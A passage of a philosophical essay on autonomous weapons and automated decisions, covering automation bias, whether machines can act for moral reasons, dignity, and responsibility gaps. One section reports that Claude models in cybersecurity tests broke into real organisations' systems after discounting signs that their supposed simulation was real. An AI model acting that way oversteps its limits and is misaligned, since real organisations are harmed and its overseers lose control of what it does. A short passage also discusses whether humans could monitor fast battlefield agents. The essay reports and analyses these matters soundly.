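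Judges show much less automation bias. In Wisconsin they disagreed with about a quarter of the recommendations they saw, and in Virginia they ignored more than half of the recommendations to avoid custody. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores. They also describe a laboratory study in which volunteers changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

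The difference probably comes more from the work than from the people. A judge has the defendant in the room, knows things that the score leaves out and usually has at least a few minutes to decide. Someone approving targets may see only what the system shows them and be under pressure to keep up with it. A safeguard that works in court may therefore not work in a targeting cell, and the bias seen with Patriot batteries may not appear in court.

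Approval may become harder as the systems improve. Davidovic considers the suggestion that people could monitor language-model agents as they gather and interpret battlefield data. An agent would make too many choices too quickly for anyone to follow, so another AI tool would have to summarise them, and that tool would also have to interpret what it saw. Davidovic leaves open whether this kind of supervision would be enough. (Whether anyone can fairly blame the person who signs off is a separate problem.)

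Reviewers need to reject an algorithm's bad suggestions and accept its good ones, so a high rate of disagreement is not a good sign in itself. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made things worse when they overrode the algorithm. An army could test its reviewers by slipping known false targets into the list and counting how many they catch.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

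In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

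People made the first mistake, and the models had some reason to believe what they were told. A new employee whose manager says that an exercise is harmless may also overlook signs that it is not. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

These incidents count against Arkin's hope that machines might avoid the "scenario fulfillment" he saw in the Vincennes disaster. The Claude models also seem to have made new information fit their existing assumptions. A weapon might make the same kind of mistake if its operators told it that all civilians had left a town and it then discounted signs that some remained.

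### Why vivid cases cannot give error rates

Calculating an error rate requires a count of all decisions as well as mistakes, and incident reports cover only some of the mistakes. For the Patriot batteries, the rate depends heavily on which total is used. A review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that the batteries engaged and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Two of the eleven targets the batteries fired at were coalition aircraft, an error rate of 18%, but they shot down only about one in 20,000 coalition flights. The first figure matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the system when it identifies a missile, and the second matters more to a pilot.

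Famous cases are also unrepresentative. People remember Petrov because he was right and because so much depended on it. Suppose a warning system raises 100 false alarms for every real attack it detects. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would be right about 99% of the time, and would have done as well as Petrov on that night in 1983. We therefore cannot tell from one success whether Petrov had good judgement or was merely sceptical.

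The Vincennes and Patriot incidents also don't allow a fair comparison between people and machines. The ship and the batteries faced different threats, and there is no record of what a machine would have done in the captain's place or what an unaided crew would have done in the battery's. Incidents are more useful for showing that a particular failure can happen, and how. A single misidentified allied plane is enough to refute a claim that a system never misidentifies aircraft, and Robodebt is a reason for any government to check the law before it automates a rule.

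The bail studies can estimate rates because courts record ordinary cases as well as failures. To do the same for targeting, armies would have to record every target the system suggests, including those reviewers reject, and find out afterwards who was actually there. They may never learn whether a person they killed was a civilian, a difficulty similar to the selective-labels problem in bail studies, where courts cannot learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

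## Whether a machine can act for moral reasons, and whether that matters

Suppose an army has good records showing that a weapon chooses the same targets as a careful soldier would. The capacity claim is then false for that weapon. Some philosophers think that using it would still wrong the people it kills, though they disagree about why.

### The racist and the sociopath

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argued that nobody can codify moral judgement, have a second argument that would apply even to this weapon. They imagine two soldiers defending their country against an invasion. One is a racist who enlists for the chance to kill members of the invaders' ethnic group. The other is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in harming people but never treats harm to them as a reason against doing anything. Both men kill only enemy soldiers and obey the rules of distinction and proportionality. Dombrovszki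 (2021) quotes the sociopath case at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

Purves and his colleagues expect us to feel that something is wrong with sending either man to fight, even though a decent soldier could have killed the same people. They think a machine is like the sociopath. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war should do so for the right reasons.
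2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or an attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of an action.
3. Machines have no such states.
4. Therefore a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, and there is something wrong with letting it decide whom to kill.

They regard this as a serious objection that other considerations can outweigh, such as a large enough saving of life.

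The law mostly doesn't require human soldiers to have good motives. A soldier who spares prisoners only because he fears a court martial has still obeyed it. Dombrovszki adds that in just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law, the requirement of right intention applies to the leaders who start a war. Whether it also applies to soldiers is disputed. He thinks it is enough if commanders give their orders with the right intention.

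Purves and his colleagues point out that Augustine, an early source of that tradition, cared about the soldier's own state of mind. They also say that we care about a police officer's motives even when he is only carrying out official duties. They are right about the officer, since most of us would want him dismissed if he arrested a burglar out of racial hatred. But if any other officer would have made the same arrest, we would not want the burglar released. The motive affects what we think of the officer much more than it affects whether the arrest should have happened.

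Our unease about the two soldiers may also come partly from how we expect such men to behave. The examples stipulate that both men always follow the rules, but a real racist would probably find excuses to break them, and a real sociopath might massacre a village if ordered to. These expectations are hard to set aside when we consult our intuitions.

### No reasons and bad reasons

A machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom had earlier defended the argument, acknowledge this in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They write that the objection "cuts both ways", and that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour the machines.

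A simple calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose killing an enemy for a good reason is better than killing him for no reason by an amount g, and killing him for a bad reason is worse by an amount b. If a share q of soldiers' killings have good motives and the rest have bad ones, the soldiers do better than the machine when

q × g > (1 − q) × b, or equivalently q > b / (g + b).

If a bad motive is three times as bad as a good one is good, soldiers would have to act from good motives in more than 75% of killings for the good to outweigh the bad.

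*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) defends the much stronger conclusion that weapons incapable of acting for wrong reasons are preferable even to troops who will probably act for the right ones. On this view, motives alone would favour human soldiers only if the soldiers were ideal. The conclusion follows only if a bad motive matters so much that a small chance of one outweighs a large chance of a good one, and it is hard to see why it should.

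Purves and his colleagues could reply that killing for no reason is itself a serious wrong, as their sociopath example is meant to show. The comparison between the sociopath and a machine is the weakest part of their argument. The sociopath disturbs us because he lacks something we expect a person to have. We don't expect it of a landmine, and we don't call a landmine callous. If someone is callous when a machine kills, it is more likely the person who sent it.

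Human unreliability therefore partly answers this version of the objection, but only if the unreliability is in people's motives. A tired soldier who mistakes a camera for a gun may have excellent motives, so evidence about fatigue and misidentification doesn't help. Evidence about motives would help, but there is little of it. The US Army's 2006 survey in Iraq recorded some alarming attitudes towards non-combatants, but it didn't cover soldiers' reasons for firing at anyone.

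The argument may also rule out too much, since a driverless car sometimes has to "choose" whom to hit and has no reasons either. Purves and his colleagues answer that cars are not built to kill and rarely face such choices. Dombrovszki accepts that the difference in purpose is real, but replies that weapons in a just war would also have a good purpose, to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner. He thinks the difference in frequency is small if we count only accidental killings of civilians, since combatants are legitimate targets. But this assumes that killing a legitimate target for no reason is not wrong, which is the point in dispute. Purves and his colleagues are also willing to apply the argument beyond weapons. They want "a high bar" for any artificial intelligence that makes life-and-death decisions, which would include a system that allocated ventilators.

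### Respect between enemies

If the machine has no attitude towards its victim, the attitude of the officer who launches it may matter instead. Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that whatever we intentionally do to another person should be "aimed at him as a subject". Nagel thought killing in war could be compatible with this principle. A soldier can respect an enemy by recognising what makes him a legitimate target, and by accepting that he would have a right to be left alone if he were a civilian. Sparrow calls this an interpersonal relationship, and suggests that it is missing when an autonomous weapon picks the target, because in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

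Sparrow then raises a problem for his own argument, which treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the officer and the people it kills. The officer does not know who they will be, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Someone who lays a mine doesn't know either, because nothing has yet determined who will step on it. If both can respect their victims, it is unclear why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon cannot.

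Sparrow therefore relies on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is wrong because it expresses contempt for the dead man, even though it causes him no suffering, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on what a society regards as contemptuous. Sparrow thinks that most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin. If they do, sending the robot expresses disrespect, whatever the officer privately feels.

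This is a real reason against the weapons, but it is not secure enough to support Sparrow's conclusion that they are "evil in themselves". Conventions change, and people who grew up with such weapons might see nothing insulting in them. Sparrow admits that it is unsettling to put weapons in this category by agreement, since the category is supposed to be independent of agreement. He replies that people once accepted chemical weapons too, and that we now think they were always wrong. But chemical weapons cause terrible suffering, which is a reason to condemn them whatever the convention.

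Human unreliability is mostly irrelevant here, because a lower error rate does not change what an act expresses, although it may still be a reason to do the act. Human unreliability does count somewhat against Nagel's requirement, because a soldier who regards the enemy as vermin has also failed to respect him.

### Dignity and the artillery shell

Christof Heyns, the former UN investigator, argued that autonomous weapons deny the dignity of the people they kill, and he would reject them even if they clearly surpassed humans at targeting. He held that a person's death should at least result from another person's deliberation. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) presents his view alongside that of Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who say that programming a robot to kill people treats "a rational being as if it were merely an object". This idea comes from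 Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as things to use.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the most forceful reply. He describes a gunner who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. Several soldiers may die, or none, and nobody has deliberated about any of them individually. Someone who programs a weapon to attack enemy combatants has also chosen a category of people, and the machine then selects one of them. In both cases the victim dies because he was a combatant in the wrong place at the wrong time. Leveringhaus argues that if the shell doesn't violate the victim's dignity, neither does the machine's selection.

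Leveringhaus uses the Kosovo war to answer the possible objection that the gunner at least knows what it is to die. NATO pilots in that war flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs at the coordinates they had received and returned to base without seeing their targets. He doubts that the value of human life was at the front of their minds. He concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten human dignity or none of them do.

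This reply should persuade anyone who accepts ordinary artillery but objects to autonomous weapons because nobody recognises the individual victim. Someone could instead conclude that artillery is also an affront to dignity, but that objection would apply to most modern warfare.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* offers a standard that a machine could meet by acting as a responsible combatant would. In a just war, an attack shows basic respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from civilians, does not target civilians and minimises incidental harm to them. If dignity requires only this, whoever behaves better shows more respect, so human unreliability fully answers the dignity objection. But Heyns would not accept the standard, since the sociopath also meets it. So human unreliability does not answer his objection, and the comparison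 with artillery is the better argument against him.

The dignity argument is stronger in court than in war. *Programmed to Obey* quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who claims that "[j]ustice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". Skerker and colleagues report his reason, which is that due process is essentially a right to question the rules and how they apply, and to appeal to someone who can understand the answer. The victim of a mortar shell never had that opportunity, so an autonomous weapon doesn't take it away. A defendant at a bail hearing does have it, and would lose something valuable if software made the final decision with no appeal to a person, even if the decision was the same.

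### What soldiers concede to each other

Skerker and colleagues look for a difference between the machine and the mortar that does not depend on knowing the victim. They begin with why soldiers may kill one another at all, which they explain as a kind of contract. A soldier who enlists gives up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, and in return he gains permission to attack them. Soldiers don't actually sign such a contract, but Skerker and colleagues think it is the best model of what soldiers on both sides owe each other.

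We can make such a concession only to someone who can have duties. Having duties requires understanding moral rules as moral and being able to judge when to hold back. Skerker and colleagues give the example of a landlord who is entitled to evict a tenant but waits because the tenant has fallen seriously ill. They doubt that a machine could understand the value of a life, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die.

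The officer cannot pass his permission to the machine either. If you let an accountant see your financial records, she may not send them to another firm, and an executive may not hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. Similarly, the enemy has conceded something to the officer that he may not give to a robot. A soldier wounded by the robot could reasonably resent the officer who sent it.

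This explains why artillery is different. A gun doesn't select anyone, so the gunner is the attacker. A missile officer on a submarine never sees his victims, but he makes the targeting decision and can think about what he has done.

Someone could object that any machine able to follow the rules of war must already be a moral agent, so soldiers could concede the right to it after all. Skerker and colleagues reply by separating three kinds of mistake. An empirical mistake is getting the facts wrong, such as taking a camera for a gun. A practical mistake is carrying out the decision badly, such as reacting too slowly. A moral mistake is giving the wrong weight to facts one has understood. A machine could break the rules less often than soldiers by making far fewer empirical and practical mistakes, without being any good at moral judgement.

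This is the most carefully worked-out version of the objection, but the contract may not have the terms Skerker and colleagues suggest. They argue that soldiers accept it partly because it benefits them, for instance by protecting them from needless suffering. If autonomous weapons reduced suffering on both sides, it seems soldiers could benefit from a contract that allowed such weapons. Skerker and colleagues would say that nobody can concede a right to a machine, but the soldiers could concede it to the officer, along with permission to use a machine. Patients do something similar when they let a surgeon use a robot.

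Human unreliability does not count against this version of the argument, because Skerker and colleagues hold that the capacity to act for moral reasons is what matters, "not the exercise of that capacity". This has the uncomfortable consequence that a soldier who could act for moral reasons but kills out of hatred has permission to attack the enemy, while a machine that kills only the same people does not. Skerker and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the weapons are always wrong, and mainly want to explain why many people find them horrifying. One of the three admits to finding death by robot no worse than death by terrorist.

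### The freedom not to fire

Leveringhaus rejects the dignity argument but thinks that when a machine kills, we lose the chance for a person at the point of attack to change their mind. Soldiers have often refused to fire at an enemy, even under orders, whereas an autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected a target.

Leveringhaus considers three difficulties. The first is that enemy combatants have no right to be spared, so it may seem that nobody loses anything they are entitled to. He answers that killing someone can be permissible without being desirable, and that pity and mercy are good motives for holding back. The second is that a bomber pilot at 15,000 feet has little opportunity for mercy, but the pilot must still decide whether to press the button. The third is that if refusing to fire is not a duty, saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of the freedom to refuse. Leveringhaus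 concedes this but puts the burden of proof on the people who want the weapons.

In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky turn this into a legal argument. They are willing to assume that autonomous weapons are more precise than soldiers and follow the law better. The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them, so it leaves room for decisions like the one George Orwell made in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He did not shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him "visibly a fellow-creature". Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would use all the force the law allows, against every legitimate target, all the time.

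Whether that fear is justified depends on the weapon's design. Arkin's ethical governor, for example, allowed an attack only if a rule required it, so it would have blocked an attack on Orwell's man unless its orders covered him. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that states plan to build one. This is a fair point about armies, which have little reason to spend money on building such restraint into their weapons.

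They also raise an objection that better design would not answer, arguing that the possibility of choosing otherwise is itself part of human dignity, for both the soldier and the person in his sights. A soldier's target can hope for a reprieve out of compassion or even "sheer whim", but when a machine attacks, its programming has already determined the outcome.

It is a mistake to value the open outcome for its own sake. Suppose a weapon's designers added a random number generator so that it spared one legitimate target in twenty. Nobody could predict whether a particular soldier would live, and he would have some grounds for hope, but hardly anyone would think the generator had restored his dignity. We value Orwell's decision because he saw another human being and responded to him. The argument about choice therefore seems to depend on the ability to act for moral reasons after all.

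Human unreliability partly answers the argument from refusal. The freedom that let Orwell hold his fire also lets soldiers murder prisoners. Shany and Shereshevsky quote Heller's reply that anyone who counts the possibility of compassion must also count the times when a soldier shows none and intentionally kills a civilian. But mercy like Orwell's mostly saves enemy soldiers, while a machine that never murdered would mostly save civilians and prisoners. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection.

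### The dead civilian and the choice from ignorance

Heller (2023) asks why the attacker's motives should matter to a dead civilian. If using a machine instead of a soldier would have saved her life, it seems monstrous to tell her family that at least the soldier who shot her was capable of moral reasoning.

This argument is powerful when the machine would kill fewer people. But if it reaches the same verdicts as the soldier, no civilian dies because the army chose the soldier. Keeping its own soldiers safer would still be a serious reason for the army to prefer the machine, but it is a different reason from saving civilians.

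Sparrow resists Heller's kind of reasoning even when the machine does better. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow suggests that the standard is perfection when innocent lives are at stake. But armies also send out human soldiers knowing that some will kill civilians unlawfully, so requiring perfection would rule out using soldiers too.

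One could also defend autonomous weapons by arguing that the people at risk would prefer them. Sparrow discusses civilians who say they would prefer autonomous weapons to badly trained and perhaps racist 19-year-olds with guns. He thinks their consent carries little moral weight, because the invading army is in effect threatening them with the soldiers if they refuse the machines. Preferring the machines may be rational, but that doesn't entitle the army to use them.

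We can remove some of this pressure by imagining someone who has to choose between the two ways of fighting without knowing who they will be in the war. They might be a civilian or a soldier, on either side. John Rawls made this kind of thought experiment famous as a test of fairness. These invented figures describe an attack on a town in which the machines make fewer mistakes but never show mercy:

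| | Deaths if soldiers attack | Deaths if machines attack |
|---|---|---|
| 900 civilians | 27 (3%) | 9 (1%) |
| 100 enemy soldiers | 40 (40%) | 50 (50%) |
| Everyone in the town | 67 (6.7%) | 59 (5.9%) |

Someone with an equal chance of being any of these 1,000 people would be safer with the machines. Including the attacking soldiers, who could stay at home if machines were used, would strengthen the case for the machines. But the machines would increase the danger to the enemy soldiers, who were already in the most danger, so someone who cared most about whoever was worst off would choose the human attackers.

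So the choice from ignorance does not automatically favour the lower total. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend autonomous weapons by treating the fair distribution of risk as the crucial moral question, rather than simply adding up lives. Their approach suits this example better than comparing totals. If the machines lowered the risk for every group, the case for them would be very strong.

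We can also use the thought experiment to measure how much dignity matters to people. Refusing the machines adds 0.8 percentage points of risk. Some people might accept that to avoid being killed by a machine, but few would accept an extra 20 points. This doesn't refute the view that the killing is wrong in itself, because people can rationally choose to risk being wronged. It does suggest that most people would not treat the objection as absolute if they might have to bear the added risk themselves.

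### What would make a machine a moral agent

Most of these objections assume that machines cannot be moral agents. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders reject this assumption in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). On their account, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine a human and a piece of software looking after a hospital patient, where either could cure or kill the patient. An observer knows the two only through a computer interface. If they behave alike as seen through the interface, Floridi and Sanders count both as moral agents. They think responsibility requires more than moral agency.

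This is a useful way to describe systems that do harm without anyone intending it. But it does not refute Purves and his colleagues, who never denied that machines can cause evil. Even if we call the weapon a moral agent in this sense, it has no regard for the people it kills.

Other philosophers think moral agency requires consciousness. Kenneth Himma argues that without it there is no real deliberation or understanding. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" because they may behave like moral agents but feel nothing. She thinks a being that has never felt pain cannot really know why it is wrong to inflict it. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, restates the dignity objection in these terms, arguing that critics of autonomous weapons should object that the machines are not conscious, rather than that they do not think.

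Haiden's version will still apply as machines get better at reasoning, but it needs an explanation of why feeling matters to the decision. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and a doctor with this condition could still treat a patient's pain as a reason to help. This shows that someone can respond to a kind of suffering they have never experienced. It does not show that a being with no feelings at all could do the same, because the doctor has presumably been frightened or sad. We also have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so neither an army nor its critics could easily show whether a weapon met the requirement.

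A system could fall between these two if it held its fire because it recognised a child and gave that fact great weight, and if it changed its verdict in the right way when the facts changed. It would have moral competence, which the weapon that spared everyone under 1.3 metres lacked. Tests can provide evidence of this competence, and it is most of what a civilian needs from a weapon. Whether the system would also be acting for a moral reason depends on whether it is enough to respond reliably to a consideration, or whether the system must also understand why the consideration matters. Purves and his colleagues require more than reliable responses, and measuring a system's error rate cannot show whether they are right to do so.

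A machine that met even their requirement would appeal less to the people who now want to replace soldiers. Arkin hoped for robots without anger or a drive to protect themselves, but a machine that valued its own life and could care about other people might also become afraid or come to hate the enemy. It could refuse an order to fire, which would give an army that wanted obedience a reason not to build it.

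## Who is responsible when a machine decides

In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The US Navy investigated and published an account of what went wrong. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, but it never punished anyone.

People use the word "responsible" to mean causing a harm, having to explain it, owing compensation for it or deserving blame for it. Someone is often responsible in one of these senses but not another. A parent may have to pay for a window that a toddler broke, and a minister may have to explain a clerk's mistake to parliament, though neither did anything wrong. We normally blame people only if they did wrong and could have avoided it.

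A machine can cause a death, and a government can pay compensation and publish a report. The dispute is mainly about blame. Many philosophers think machines cannot deserve blame because they are not moral agents. If no person deserves it either, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning that someone ought to answer for the harm but no one can fairly be made to.

### Losing control of a lift

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias uses the example of a candle to show that responsibility depends on control. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are normally responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently. A product's instructions give its user those facts.

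Matthias thinks that machines that learn break this arrangement. He describes lifts in an office tower that adapt to the traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since it installed them. Nor could it have removed all such errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. The argument runs like this:

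1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use will do some things that nobody could foresee or control.
3. Therefore nobody deserves blame for those things.

The second step can still apply to the many systems that stop learning before deployment, because large neural networks are hard to predict even when they no longer change. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) point out that users of such a system may not know what mistakes it could make, or why, and so cannot restrict its use to avoid them.

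Matthias did not want to ban learning machines. He thought people would refuse to give them up, so morality and the law would have to adapt. Others used the same responsibility gap to argue that armies must not use autonomous weapons.

### A strike on surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has not mistaken them for anyone else or misunderstood its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. If an officer had programmed the aircraft to kill prisoners, we could charge the officer, but Sparrow supposes that nobody did.

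Blaming the programmers would be fair if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. Sparrow also thinks that an autonomous system can, by its nature, make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

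The usual proposal is to hold the commander who sent the aircraft responsible, as armies already do with officers when artillery shells land off target. But unlike an artillery officer, this commander did not choose the target; the aircraft did. The commander's orders influenced that choice but did not determine it, and Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish someone for a decision they did not control.

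The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. We could lock it up, destroy it or give it electric shocks, but Sparrow argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered. Its suffering would have to matter to us enough that, if we later found it innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. An army would gain little by building such a machine, because sending it into battle would be as troubling as sending a soldier.

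Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe our enemies this minimum of respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute a war crime without a defendant. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, including anti-personnel mines.

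The argument works only if a machine can be independent enough to free its commander from blame without being independent enough to deserve blame itself. Sparrow defends this possibility by comparing such machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions in battle but are too young to fully understand what they are doing.

He did not think the weapons of 2007 had reached this point, and compared them to other long-range weapons that sometimes go astray. More realistically, the strike he described would be a mistake, made for example because the software had never learned to recognise a white flag. It would be easier to blame people for such a mistake, because people decided what the software should learn and that it was ready.

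### Blame for the decision to launch

The most natural reply is that people who use a weapon knowing its risks are responsible for that choice. Suppose tests show that an aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers in one mission out of 200, and a general orders 1,000 missions. We should expect about five such attacks, and the chance of none is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The general cannot know which missions will go wrong, but he can foresee that at least one almost certainly will.

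Matthias says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This seems wrong, because we blame drunk drivers for taking a risk even though they do not know whom they will hit, or whether they will hit anyone.

The comparison with child soldiers also supports this reply. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of conscripting children under 15 and using them in fighting. He did not control each child's decisions, but he was to blame for putting guns in their hands. However, the court did not convict him of the killings they committed.

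How much blame the general deserves depends on whether the risk was reasonable. If he skipped the tests or ignored a safer alternative, he was reckless. If he took every sensible precaution and any other way of fighting would have killed more people, he may deserve no blame. Not knowing the risk is a poor excuse, because launching a weapon when nobody knows what it might do is usually itself reckless.

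Simpson and Müller, who defend autonomous weapons by asking whether they distribute risk fairly, accept that some killings will be nobody's fault. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* explains their view with a bridge that engineers correctly designed to survive the worst rain in 500 years. If the worst rain in 1,000 years destroys it, nobody is to blame. The essay objects that we would still blame a soldier who committed a war crime, even if the army had reduced that risk through better training. That is true, but only because the soldier chose to commit the crime, so it does not show that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death.

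The responsibility gap is therefore smaller than Sparrow suggests. Someone is to blame if the risk was unreasonable, and if it was reasonable, it is not clear that anyone should be. The remaining disagreement is about deaths that look like murders but have no murderer, which Sparrow thinks are worse than accidents because the machine chose to kill. If the machine is not a moral agent, I see little reason to treat its choice as more than the cause of an accident, though relatives who saw the white flags go up may disagree.

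### Volunteers and chains of command

Some people think we could close the gap by deciding beforehand who will answer for the machine. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do, even if that person has no other causal link to what happens.

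Agreeing to take responsibility for a machine's decision could work for compensation and explanation. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend doesn't pay. But agreeing to take the blame does not make you guilty. If a woman volunteers to serve her brother's prison sentence, a court that accepts her offer has punished the wrong person. *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Cantrell, 2021) reports a similar objection from Bonnie Docherty, who campaigns for a ban and thinks holding a commander responsible would be neither fair nor legally viable.

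The proposal may still do some good. A general who might go to prison for a weapon's mistakes would want to see the test results, and if no general would sign, the government would have reason to doubt the weapon. But the army might instead get the signature from a junior officer who was in no position to refuse.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places responsibility with the whole chain of command, which already divides it among people at different levels. This fits how weapons are built and used. Suppose ten officials each approve a shortcut that adds a 1% chance of disaster. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Although each official accepted only a small risk, the army took on a large one, and someone senior should have been adding up the risks.

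An army can pay compensation, open its records and change its procedures long after the people involved have retired. It cannot suffer, so by Sparrow's test we could not punish it any more than we could punish the aircraft. But its members can lose their jobs, feel ashamed and do better next time.

A familiar problem with sharing responsibility is that everyone involved can blame someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible. Collective responsibility therefore helps the victims most when the army has recorded who made each decision.

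### Doing without a culprit

Automated decisions may not create a special gap in responsibility. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding people responsible is a flexible process that can adapt to new technologies as it has to other changes.

One of Matthias's own examples supports him. If a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole during a Martian sandstorm, with each radio signal taking 20 minutes to arrive, we do not look for someone to blame. Society bears the loss through taxes and insurance, as it does for many accidents. We could treat the stranded executive the same way.

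This argument is less convincing in the case of the surrendering soldiers. The usual response to such a killing is to look for a suspect, and the dead men's families would not accept an insurance payment in place of an investigation. Tigard may be right that our practices can adapt, but somebody still has to adapt them, for example by requiring weapons to keep records that investigators can read.

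John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, every option does some wrong or leaves a serious moral claim unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may choose as well as anyone could and still feel guilty for years. Letting a machine choose might spare the doctor that guilt.

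It is humane to want to spare doctors the real burden of choosing which patient gets a ventilator. But if a machine made the choice, the hospital would still have chosen the machine's rule, or bought the machine without knowing its rule. The family of the patient who died would still be owed an explanation. The doctor's distress may also be useful, because people who find a choice unbearable try to avoid facing it again, perhaps by buying a second ventilator.

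The argument also applies only where every option is bad. Bombing men who have surrendered is not a tragic choice, because the attacker could have left them alone. If machines made it easier to escape blame, officials would have a reason to describe ordinary choices as tragic.

### Punishing the machine

The Gradient essay considers whether the machine itself could be responsible, an idea most people reject. It proposes giving future military robots "machine guilt", an internal state, not necessarily felt, that represents what the robot did wrong and how serious it was, and that changes how the robot acts in future. Human guilt works partly like this, because other people's criticism prompts us to rethink what we did.

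The essay argues that such a robot could deserve blame within the area it was built for, because it could recognise a wrong, acknowledge it and improve. We could then disable or destroy it in a way that expressed condemnation. If punishing people is justified because it deters, teaches or restores trust, punishing robots might do the same. If only the offender's pain is missing, the essay suggests we should question our desire to inflict it.

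People may also be more willing to blame machines than Sparrow expects. In one experiment the essay describes, a robot called Robovie ran a game of finding hidden items, then wrongly told participants they had not found enough to win. Experimenters secretly controlled the robot, but 71% of participants thought it was acting on its own. Afterwards, 65% held it accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable for a mistake.

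This tells us how people feel about robots, not what robots deserve. A machine that responds to criticism would be safer than one that does not, which is a good reason to build it. But engineers can correct a machine without condemning it, and the essay admits that we might design robots so that telling them about a mistake is enough. Punishment would then serve only the people watching. Also, if 500 aircraft run the software that bombed the soldiers, destroying one would leave the fault in the other 499, and correcting all of them would leave it unclear which one we had punished.

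Ceremonially scrapping an aircraft might also do harm, because it could let an army avoid awkward questions about who decided the aircraft was ready for war.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can absorb the blame for automated systems and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This is the opposite problem to a responsibility gap, because someone does take the blame, even though they had little control.

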